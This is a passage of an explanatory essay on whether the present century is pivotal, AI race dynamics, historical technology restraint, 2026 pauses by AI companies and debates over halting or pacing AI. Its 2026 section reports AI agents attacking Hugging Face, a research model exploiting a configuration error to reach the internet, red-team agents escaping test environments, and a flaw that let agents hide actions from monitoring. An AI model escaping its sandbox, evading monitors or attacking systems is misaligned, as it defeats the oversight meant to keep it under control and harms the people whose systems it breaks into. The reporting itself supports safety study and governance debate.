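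Mogensen therefore lets the size of the future population be uncertain, which changes the calculation. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions and counting those now alive, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over the possible futures. It is not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people when he wrote, is the last. That possibility alone contributes

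0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

or about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still small, but mainly because few of the people alive at any time can be among its most influential million. Asking about centuries instead of people removes that effect. If there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it is the most influential one left. This corrects the arithmetic fairly, but a last century whose people could do nothing to save themselves would hardly be influential in MacAskill's sense.

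In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if humanity has a long future, the suspicious coincidence is that we are alive so early in it. Among a trillion trillion people, the chance of being one of the first hundred billion is one in ten trillion. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, the chance of being alive now is only ten times smaller. So anyone who believes in a vast future has already accepted nearly all of the improbability of living now. The alternatives are that the future is short, that we live in a simulation or that we are badly confused.

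Shlegeris sees nothing odd about people being influential if they do live early in history, because they all still live on one planet. He adds that MacAskill's base-rate argument also counts against saving. Someone who could multiply her money 17,000-fold for the benefit of later generations would be in an extraordinary position too, and by MacAskill's reasoning she should doubt that she is in one.

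MacAskill accepts part of this. He agrees that living on a single planet and in a period of exceptionally fast growth makes our time unusual, and he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He denies that the evidence favours us over people in the next few centuries. But his concession greatly raises the chance that ours is the most influential century. If that century were certain to fall within the next 3,000 years, and each of the 30 centuries were equally likely, ours would have a one in 30 chance.

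The inductive argument also has problems. Mogensen notes that it implies we are more influential than any of the about 100 billion people who came before us, which the base-rate argument gives us reason to distrust. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to treat a lasting change in society's values as direct spending. If investment means using resources now for a payoff in the distant future, everything a donor does for the distant future is investment.

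Even a clear upward trend in influence would not show that saving is better. Suppose a dollar spent directly did 10 units of good in 1900, 20 in 1960 and 40 today, and a dollar invested at each date did the same amount. Influence would have quadrupled, but spending and investing would still be equally good. Saving is better only if investing does more good than spending, and MacAskill's history covers only spending.

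Shlegeris adds that the rise can't continue for ever if it reflects growing danger, because a civilisation whose risk keeps rising doesn't last. He still partly agrees with the conclusion, since he thinks the year in which someone builds the first superintelligence will probably matter more than this one.

### The case for this century

Holden Karnofsky's reply to the base-rate argument, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), starts from less extreme odds. He supposes a 10 percent chance that humanity launches a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, that gives each about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch. MacAskill's point about growth leads to a similar figure. At 2 percent a year, the economy after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth has to end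 before then. If the most influential time has a 10 percent chance of falling in a period of fast growth, this century's chance is again about one in 1,000.

The rest of Karnofsky's case depends on AI. *The "most important century" blog post series* argues that AI able to automate research would restore the old feedback between wealth, population and new ideas. Karnofsky multiplies three estimates:

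- a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate all the work behind scientific and technological progress arrives by 2100;
- given that, at least a 50 percent chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events;
- given both, at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years.

Together these give at least 17 percent, within the 15 to 30 percent he claims for this being the most important century. Raising the probability from one in 1,000 to 17 percent takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200, which is demanding but far less than ten million.

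Some of that evidence can be used without knowing how AI works. Karnofsky cites a report that estimates a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100, based only on how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Substituting this for the first estimate lowers the total to 5 percent, so even a forecaster who ignored how AI works would have reason to go above one in 1,000. However, the other two estimates are Karnofsky's own judgements, and the third depends on lock-in, which he has called a weak point of his case.

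*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can compare the importance of two centuries and that Karnofsky's case is a long chain of vague inferences. It cites a point by the economist Philip Trammell that if doubters drop out at different steps, the people who reach the end feel very secure, because most of those who studied any one step accepted it. This is a good reason not to count believers' agreement as evidence, but it doesn't identify a false step. The objection about comparing centuries applies better to the series' title than to its argument, since Karnofsky's three estimates concern definite events and don't require ranking centuries.

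AI that can do all research could arrive this century without making this the most important century. If two more revolutions of the same size followed before anything became permanent, one of them might matter more.

### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Karnofsky. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that the present is nothing special, while the other looks at the mechanism behind a change. He said the second had better predicted the spread of the coronavirus, the timing of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

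He also argued that the following five to ten years would be special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If more investment brings more progress, AI should advance unusually far in those years.

MacAskill regretted that the comparison was not more formal, and acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his views. Without a list drawn up in advance, nobody can tell how many confident forecasts of the second kind failed. A few successful predictions also could not overcome odds of a hundred million to one, so his new position makes sense only if the right starting odds were much shorter, as Ord had argued.

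MacAskill's work now mostly concerns choices people will face soon, including the challenges that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls "forks in the road". By the time of an April 2026 interview (Wiblin 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*), he was asking how far AI systems should have aims of their own instead of just carrying out their users' wishes.

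### Leverage without a hinge

The leverage claim can hold even if some other decisions in history matter more than those made before or during the transition. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes John Adams, later the second US president, as writing that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 set up a system of government that still exists, but it did not end slavery. Abolishing slavery took a civil war and an amendment in 1865. Both decisions had lasting effects, and the delegates in 1787 did not need to know which would matter more before trying to get theirs right.

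A decision can also be decisive when MacAskill's measure is low, because the measure concerns what one more unit of resources would achieve. If many donors already support a safeguard, another dollar may add almost nothing, even though the outcome depends on whether the safeguard exists. (Whether deliberate decisions take effect at all is a separate question.)

Someone choosing between spending and saving needs to compare the present only with times to which she can pass resources. MacAskill considers a restricted hypothesis that compares us only with people in the next thousand years. He still thinks it is unlikely, because some later generation in that period would probably know more. How long it makes sense to wait depends on how soon the opportunity might end.

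Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard takes five years to build and that a fast AI transition has a 10 percent chance of starting in any year. If a donor pays for the work today, the safeguard has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of being ready in time. If she first invests the money for five years at 5 percent, it grows by 28 percent, but the chance falls to 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Even if 28 percent more money buys 28 percent more safety, waiting reduces the expected benefit by about a quarter. At that rate of return, waiting is better only if the yearly chance of the transition is below about 5 percent.

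In the worked example, the 1 percent chance per century that the future becomes fixed is far below the break-even rate. After 200 years, there would still be a 98 percent chance that the future was open, and the fund would be 17,000 times as large. A prior that gives this century a one in 100 chance of being decisive therefore does not justify spending now. The case for spending soon depends on specific evidence that an AI transition may come within years or decades.

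Both calculations leave out things that could change the answer. Later donors may know more, which favours waiting. A fund might lose its original purpose, or a government might confiscate it. During a fast transition, investments could rise sharply in value, or property rights could fail.

Researchers can also take a middle course between working on specific problems now and waiting. Shlegeris quotes Ord's example of someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another part of the problem was more urgent or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Waiting would have protected her from that mistake. But researchers can recruit and train others for an event that looks a few decades away without yet knowing exactly which problems they will face. Shlegeris distinguishes this from saving for no particular purpose, perhaps for billions of years. Karnofsky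 similarly advises taking whatever actions are robustly good today and otherwise getting into a better position to act later. Using money saved for the transition would also require people who knew how to spend it well, and they take years to train.

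## Can deliberate decisions change the outcome?

Safeguards are worthwhile only if deliberate decisions can change how an AI transition goes. A company that holds back alone probably changes little when several rivals are close behind it. But scientists and governments have sometimes restrained dangerous technologies by acting together. In 2026 leading AI companies paused training or withheld models for periods of eleven days to several months. Those decisions changed schedules and led to some repairs, but nobody can tell whether they will matter in the long run.

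### Why choice might be weak

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. Jedlička describes a weaker version, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. The best evidence for determinism is how often people invent the same thing at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, so people would have had telephones even if Bell had given up.

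Cases like this are good evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom matters when others are close behind, but weaker evidence about what people do with an invention once it exists. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares inventing a technology to opening a door. People decide whether to open it, and then whether to go through. Roland recognises that the two decisions can merge, because those who want to go through can pay others to open the door. A company that builds AI to automate its own research makes both decisions at once.

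Competition explains why people might cross a threshold they fear. Vinge thought a ban on superhuman AI would only ensure that somebody else built it first. Likewise, a developer may believe that slower progress would be safer but refuse to slow down because a less careful rival would take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can produce this kind of race to the bottom.

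### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model.

1. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
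4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution gives a team an advantage as large as the best possible team's lead in ability over the worst.

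Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

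s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes out above 1, every team takes full precautions.

Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own ability takes bigger risks if it is weak. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. It can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e before the second team has a reason to undercut it. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.3 between bitter rivals, and 0.6 if enmity is half as strong. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

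| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Knowledge of ability also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. For example, when the weight on ability (μ) is 5 and hostility (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

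People can change most of the model's inputs, though it is sometimes read as proof that restraint is futile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They think people can do least about μ, which depends mainly on the technology.

Under the same payoffs, one team can lower the risk by acting alone. Take two bitter rivals with μ at 1, neither of which knows how able it is, so that both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one switches to complete safety and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster barely falls, from 50 to 44 percent. But if the careful team commits to complete safety in advance and its rival believes it, the rival's best choice rises to about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12 percent. The careful team also does better than when both chose 0.5, because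 it now wins a third of the races and never causes a disaster.

With five teams, the careful one almost never wins. The other four keep racing much as before, and the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 percent. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a real laboratory that stops while its competitors advance loses its position without achieving its wider safety aims.

The percentages are useful for comparing situations, but not for forecasting. The model includes no regulator and no small accidents that might frighten everyone into taking more care. It also assumes that every team knows its own level of risk, so it understates the danger from an overconfident developer. And precautions don't always slow a developer down, since a company whose AI agents break into other firms' computers may lose weeks dealing with the consequences.

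### Inevitability as a belief

Competition depends partly on what competitors expect. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful people believed it was. A company that is certain somebody will build such a system worries mainly about coming second, so it speeds up. Its rivals then see more evidence that nobody will stop.

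Fisher and Severini trace the belief back to well before computers. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams looked at how quickly coal output doubled and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Sceptics have trusted curves too. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off, fitted such a curve to the internet in 2005 and expected use to settle at about 72 percent. Use in the United States is now around 92 percent.

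They think disagreement about the future of AI rests on assumptions that technical knowledge can't settle. These include whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how much of history is relevant to a forecast, and whether new ideas will keep overcoming the obstacles to progress. They suspect that even surveys of experts, which look more neutral, reflect the convictions of a movement. In one set of surveys that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence*, about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that its creators had organised.

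In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If leaders in several countries reason this way, each can point to the others as proof that stopping is infeasible.

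Fisher and Severini's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much of the spending on AI comes from a belief in inevitability. Companies would compete for customers even without that belief, and a self-fulfilling belief can still be true. But a forecast that nobody will slow AI down is partly a forecast of what people will decide, so it is poor evidence that those decisions don't matter.

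### Restraint in the past

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than feared.

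The field was small, and most of its money came from public bodies that could refuse to fund anyone who broke the rules. Few companies had a stake in the research yet. AI developers, by contrast, have shareholders, and much of the work they would have to postpone is their main business. Even in biology, not everyone showed restraint. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a vast weapons programme that used the new genetic methods.

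The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, was more demanding and has lasted longer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty two years later. Its members have since phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. The treaty encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those that didn't. When factories in eastern China began releasing one of the banned chemicals again in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the emissions, which later fell.

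Phasing out chlorofluorocarbons differed from restricting AI because manufacturers could develop substitutes, and no government expected better refrigerants to bring it global dominance. A secret AI training run also leaves no gas in the atmosphere for monitors to detect, although the data centre and its electricity supply would be hard to hide.

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because rivals did expect them to decide wars. Restraint came late and was partial. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s before treaties and the end of the Cold War brought it down to about 12,000. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Efforts to stop the weapons spreading to more countries went better. President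 Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. A treaty helped, as did alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

AI is in some ways harder to control than nuclear weapons. A thief can copy an AI model as quickly as any other file, whereas uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can measure. The AI that could help design a weapon also writes software for paying customers, while only governments buy warheads. But only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict them in roughly the way they restrict enriched uranium.

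The moratorium and the ozone treaty are hard to reconcile with strong determinism, because people gave up things they were able to do. They are weaker evidence that rivals will hold back from a technology they expect to give them power, such as AI.

### Jedlička's social singularity

Each of those responses followed a discovery or a warning that people could check. Jedlička thinks a large response to AI could come before the threshold. He distinguishes the technological singularity from a *social singularity*, his term for a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. It occurs when reactions to that prospect go beyond ordinary protests or regulatory delays and become strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI.

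Expectations can change the outcome because people act on them. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fisher and Severini describe a belief in AI that fulfils itself in a similar way, but Jedlička points out that the belief can also defeat itself if people who expect the singularity organise to prevent it. He does not claim to know what will happen. A revolt might end AI development, governments might suppress the revolt and strengthen the AI companies, or people might ignore the warnings.

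He describes several mechanisms through which a smooth technological trend could split into different futures:

- People respond to their interpretation of AI as well as to its effects. Workers may blame AI for layoffs that a company made for other reasons.
- Groups that live off AI may become "AI-loyalists", while people who lose work or independence to it organise against them.
- Early decisions can become hard to reverse. Parliament settled the dispute over the width of British railway tracks in 1846, and Jedlička thinks that early decisions about how to train AI could leave similar traces in later systems.
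- Institutions differ between countries, so AI may spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States.
- Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

Jedlička uses these mechanisms to criticise scenarios in which humanity loses control slowly, including gradual disempowerment. He thinks they portray people as onlookers and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He also discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He considers that assumption highly unlikely, since AI already provokes strikes, lawmaking and rivalry between states.

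Defenders of the gradual scenarios can reply, in part, that people who lose their bargaining power slowly may object only when objecting no longer works. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help security forces prevent a revolution. Opposition is therefore most likely to matter early, while companies still need workers and governments still need voters.

Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830 were more successful. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička also cites recent events, such as the Hollywood writers' strike of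 2023, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data, but he concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

The psychological evidence is even narrower. In a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), children formed bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. That supports the claim about attachment, but it is far from showing that people loyal to AI would form a political movement. Jedlička also does not say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so anyone using the concept could probably recognise one only afterwards.

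### What AI companies did in 2026

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is a small test of whether expected dangers can slow development despite competition. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February and said it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts similar behaviour, since the leading team's safety depends on its lead.

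Yet Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model at about that time. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had delayed the release from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, a company can give up a serious commercial advantage for safety without a binding promise, though the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

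OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it began rewriting its main safety document, as Axios reported. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

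On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. During the pause it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

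This is the clearest case in which a pause came with a known improvement. OpenAI found escape routes in a test before training resumed, although it could have run the test without pausing. The repairs are also hard to judge from outside. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The public did not learn until 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier.

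Anthropic's main delay came in November, when it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. No incident prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and postponing it gave the company at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

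Anthropic added a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. The rule sets a minimum length for each round of the self-improvement feedback loop. Its effect depends on how long the rest of the round takes. If a new model arrived every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15 percent of the time each model has to help build the next. Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, which would take up most or all of that time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

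Amodei says AI can't yet create its own successor without human help, so the 14-day rule responds to something that hasn't happened. That makes it a modest example of what Jedlička describes. It falls well short of a social singularity because one company adopted the rule and can change it.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, provides some evidence for the delay. It mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. In the race model, one team's caution makes its rival safer only if the rival believes in it, so better proof could make the same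 restraint more effective.

Anthropic suffered no immediate, visible harm from competition. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news broke, according to Techtrenches.dev, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it still had recent products to sell. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that a rich company can withstand a short delay than that any company could withstand a long one.

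The effect on rivals is also unclear. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier while showing that responsible practices are possible, hoping others will adopt them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could be real, and we can't tell from the delays which is larger. Lifland (2026) welcomes the new steps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, even a fully observed six-week delay would make little difference.

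Judging the pauses would require knowing what would have happened without them. A delayed training run might later catch up by using better methods or more chips. An agent that OpenAI prevented from escaping might have done nothing serious. Scientists could estimate what the ozone treaty achieved because they understood the chemistry. In 2009 a team led by NASA researchers simulated a world without restrictions on the chemicals and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development that they could use to estimate the effect of a six-week delay.

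## Should societies stop, slow down or press on, and who should decide?

Whether to stop, slow down or press on with AI development depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to end in catastrophe, and how much taking longer would reduce that risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain will want a halt, while someone who expects a year or two of extra safety work to remove much of the danger will want to slow down. If the danger is small, or if waiting would not reduce it, the main effect of delay is that people die whom better medicine could have saved. People also disagree about whose interests count and who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf.

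### Stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, including its makers. If so, no country would gain by building one first, and every government has a selfish reason to join a ban.

Bostrom (2026) explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to agree a treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

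A limit on chips would not hold for long without the ban on research. If software efficiency triples every year, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of 243 times as many after five years. But enforcing the ban would mean policing papers and private conversations as well as data centres, which is harder and much more intrusive.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025, requires less certainty about doom. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its signatories, who range from Geoffrey Hinton to the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, need not think catastrophe likely, only that developers should have to show safety first. But scientists might go on disagreeing long after the safety problem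 was solved, and the statement doesn't explain who would enforce the ban.

Every proposal for a halt assumes that delay would make the world safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but also prolongs the time in which people face other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, without a superintelligence to help. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with these other risks.

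A halt could also go wrong in practice. Bostrom warns that work might move underground or to less careful countries, that an exemption for national security could push AI into the military, and that enforcement could make governments more totalitarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI's abilities could jump suddenly once it was lifted. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid that jump by banning the research too, which would require even more enforcement.

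### Slowing down

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows, without giving it up. Amodei called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

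Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or seriously deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show the relevant faults, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

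Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. In a second essay, in November, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

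Slowing down works only if developers can use the extra time to make AI safer and can tell when they have done enough. A developer who slows down but does too little safety work only postpones the danger. Mowshowitz objects that the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft. Unless China also agrees to slow down, the delay can last no longer than the American lead, which may be shorter than the year or two he wants.

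A much longer slowdown needs an international agreement. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the name "Plan A" for a scenario in which governments have the will to make a strong agreement and slow AI for perhaps ten years. He and five others produced *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite it on how countries might verify such agreements and deter others from rapidly expanding automated research.

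Other company leaders have endorsed pacing in much looser terms. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators, while Musk posted that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not slow self-improvement, because companies use their newest systems for research before they release them.

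### Keeping the option to stop

Governments could also build the means to stop AI development without yet deciding to use them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe such an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI internationally. They want governments to then halt development, but people who oppose a halt today could still support having the switch in case it is needed later.

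McAleese similarly recommends actions that help whether or not delay is wise. One is differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The approach relies on leaders getting a clear warning early enough to act. An intelligence explosion might give little usable warning, since even an observer with ideal records could need most of a year to recognise one. A government that waited for proof could have a working switch but no time to negotiate its use. It could avoid this by setting the trigger in advance, such as a certain share of research done without people, but companies would then have an incentive to underreport that share.

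### Pressing on

Altman made a moderate case for going ahead in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controlled too much of it. He expected some things to go badly wrong, but thought society would learn and adapt quickly. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

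Delaying superintelligence could mean more deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might eventually prevent most of those deaths. Amodei accepts much of this. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants AI development to slow down.

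Delaying frontier AI by a year would not necessarily delay every cure by a year. New treatments must go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world, and existing AI can help with some of this work while developers hold back more capable systems. Slowing AI would lead to the most deaths if only superintelligence could find the important cures.

Supporters of pressing on also appeal to competition between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's argument depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

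Altman's confidence depends on society being able to correct its mistakes, which is far more plausible for lost jobs or bad products than for a takeover by AI or a permanent dictatorship. His support for pacing in 2026 suggests he no longer thinks ordinary adaptation is enough.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies the estimates of r, presents two simple models of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In the first, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries some risk of extinction each year people use it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent risk of extinction therefore costs each person about 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. At a 2 percent risk, the cost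 rises to about 12 percent and exceeds the gain, so in this model people should never start using AI.

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, how long a society should keep using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. The society should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4 percent risk.

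Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble, taken when people adopt the AI. The case of γ = 2 shows why even unlimited wealth may not justify much risk. Let c be consumption, with today's level set at 1. With death counted as zero, the wellbeing from one year of life is then

u = 7 − 1/c

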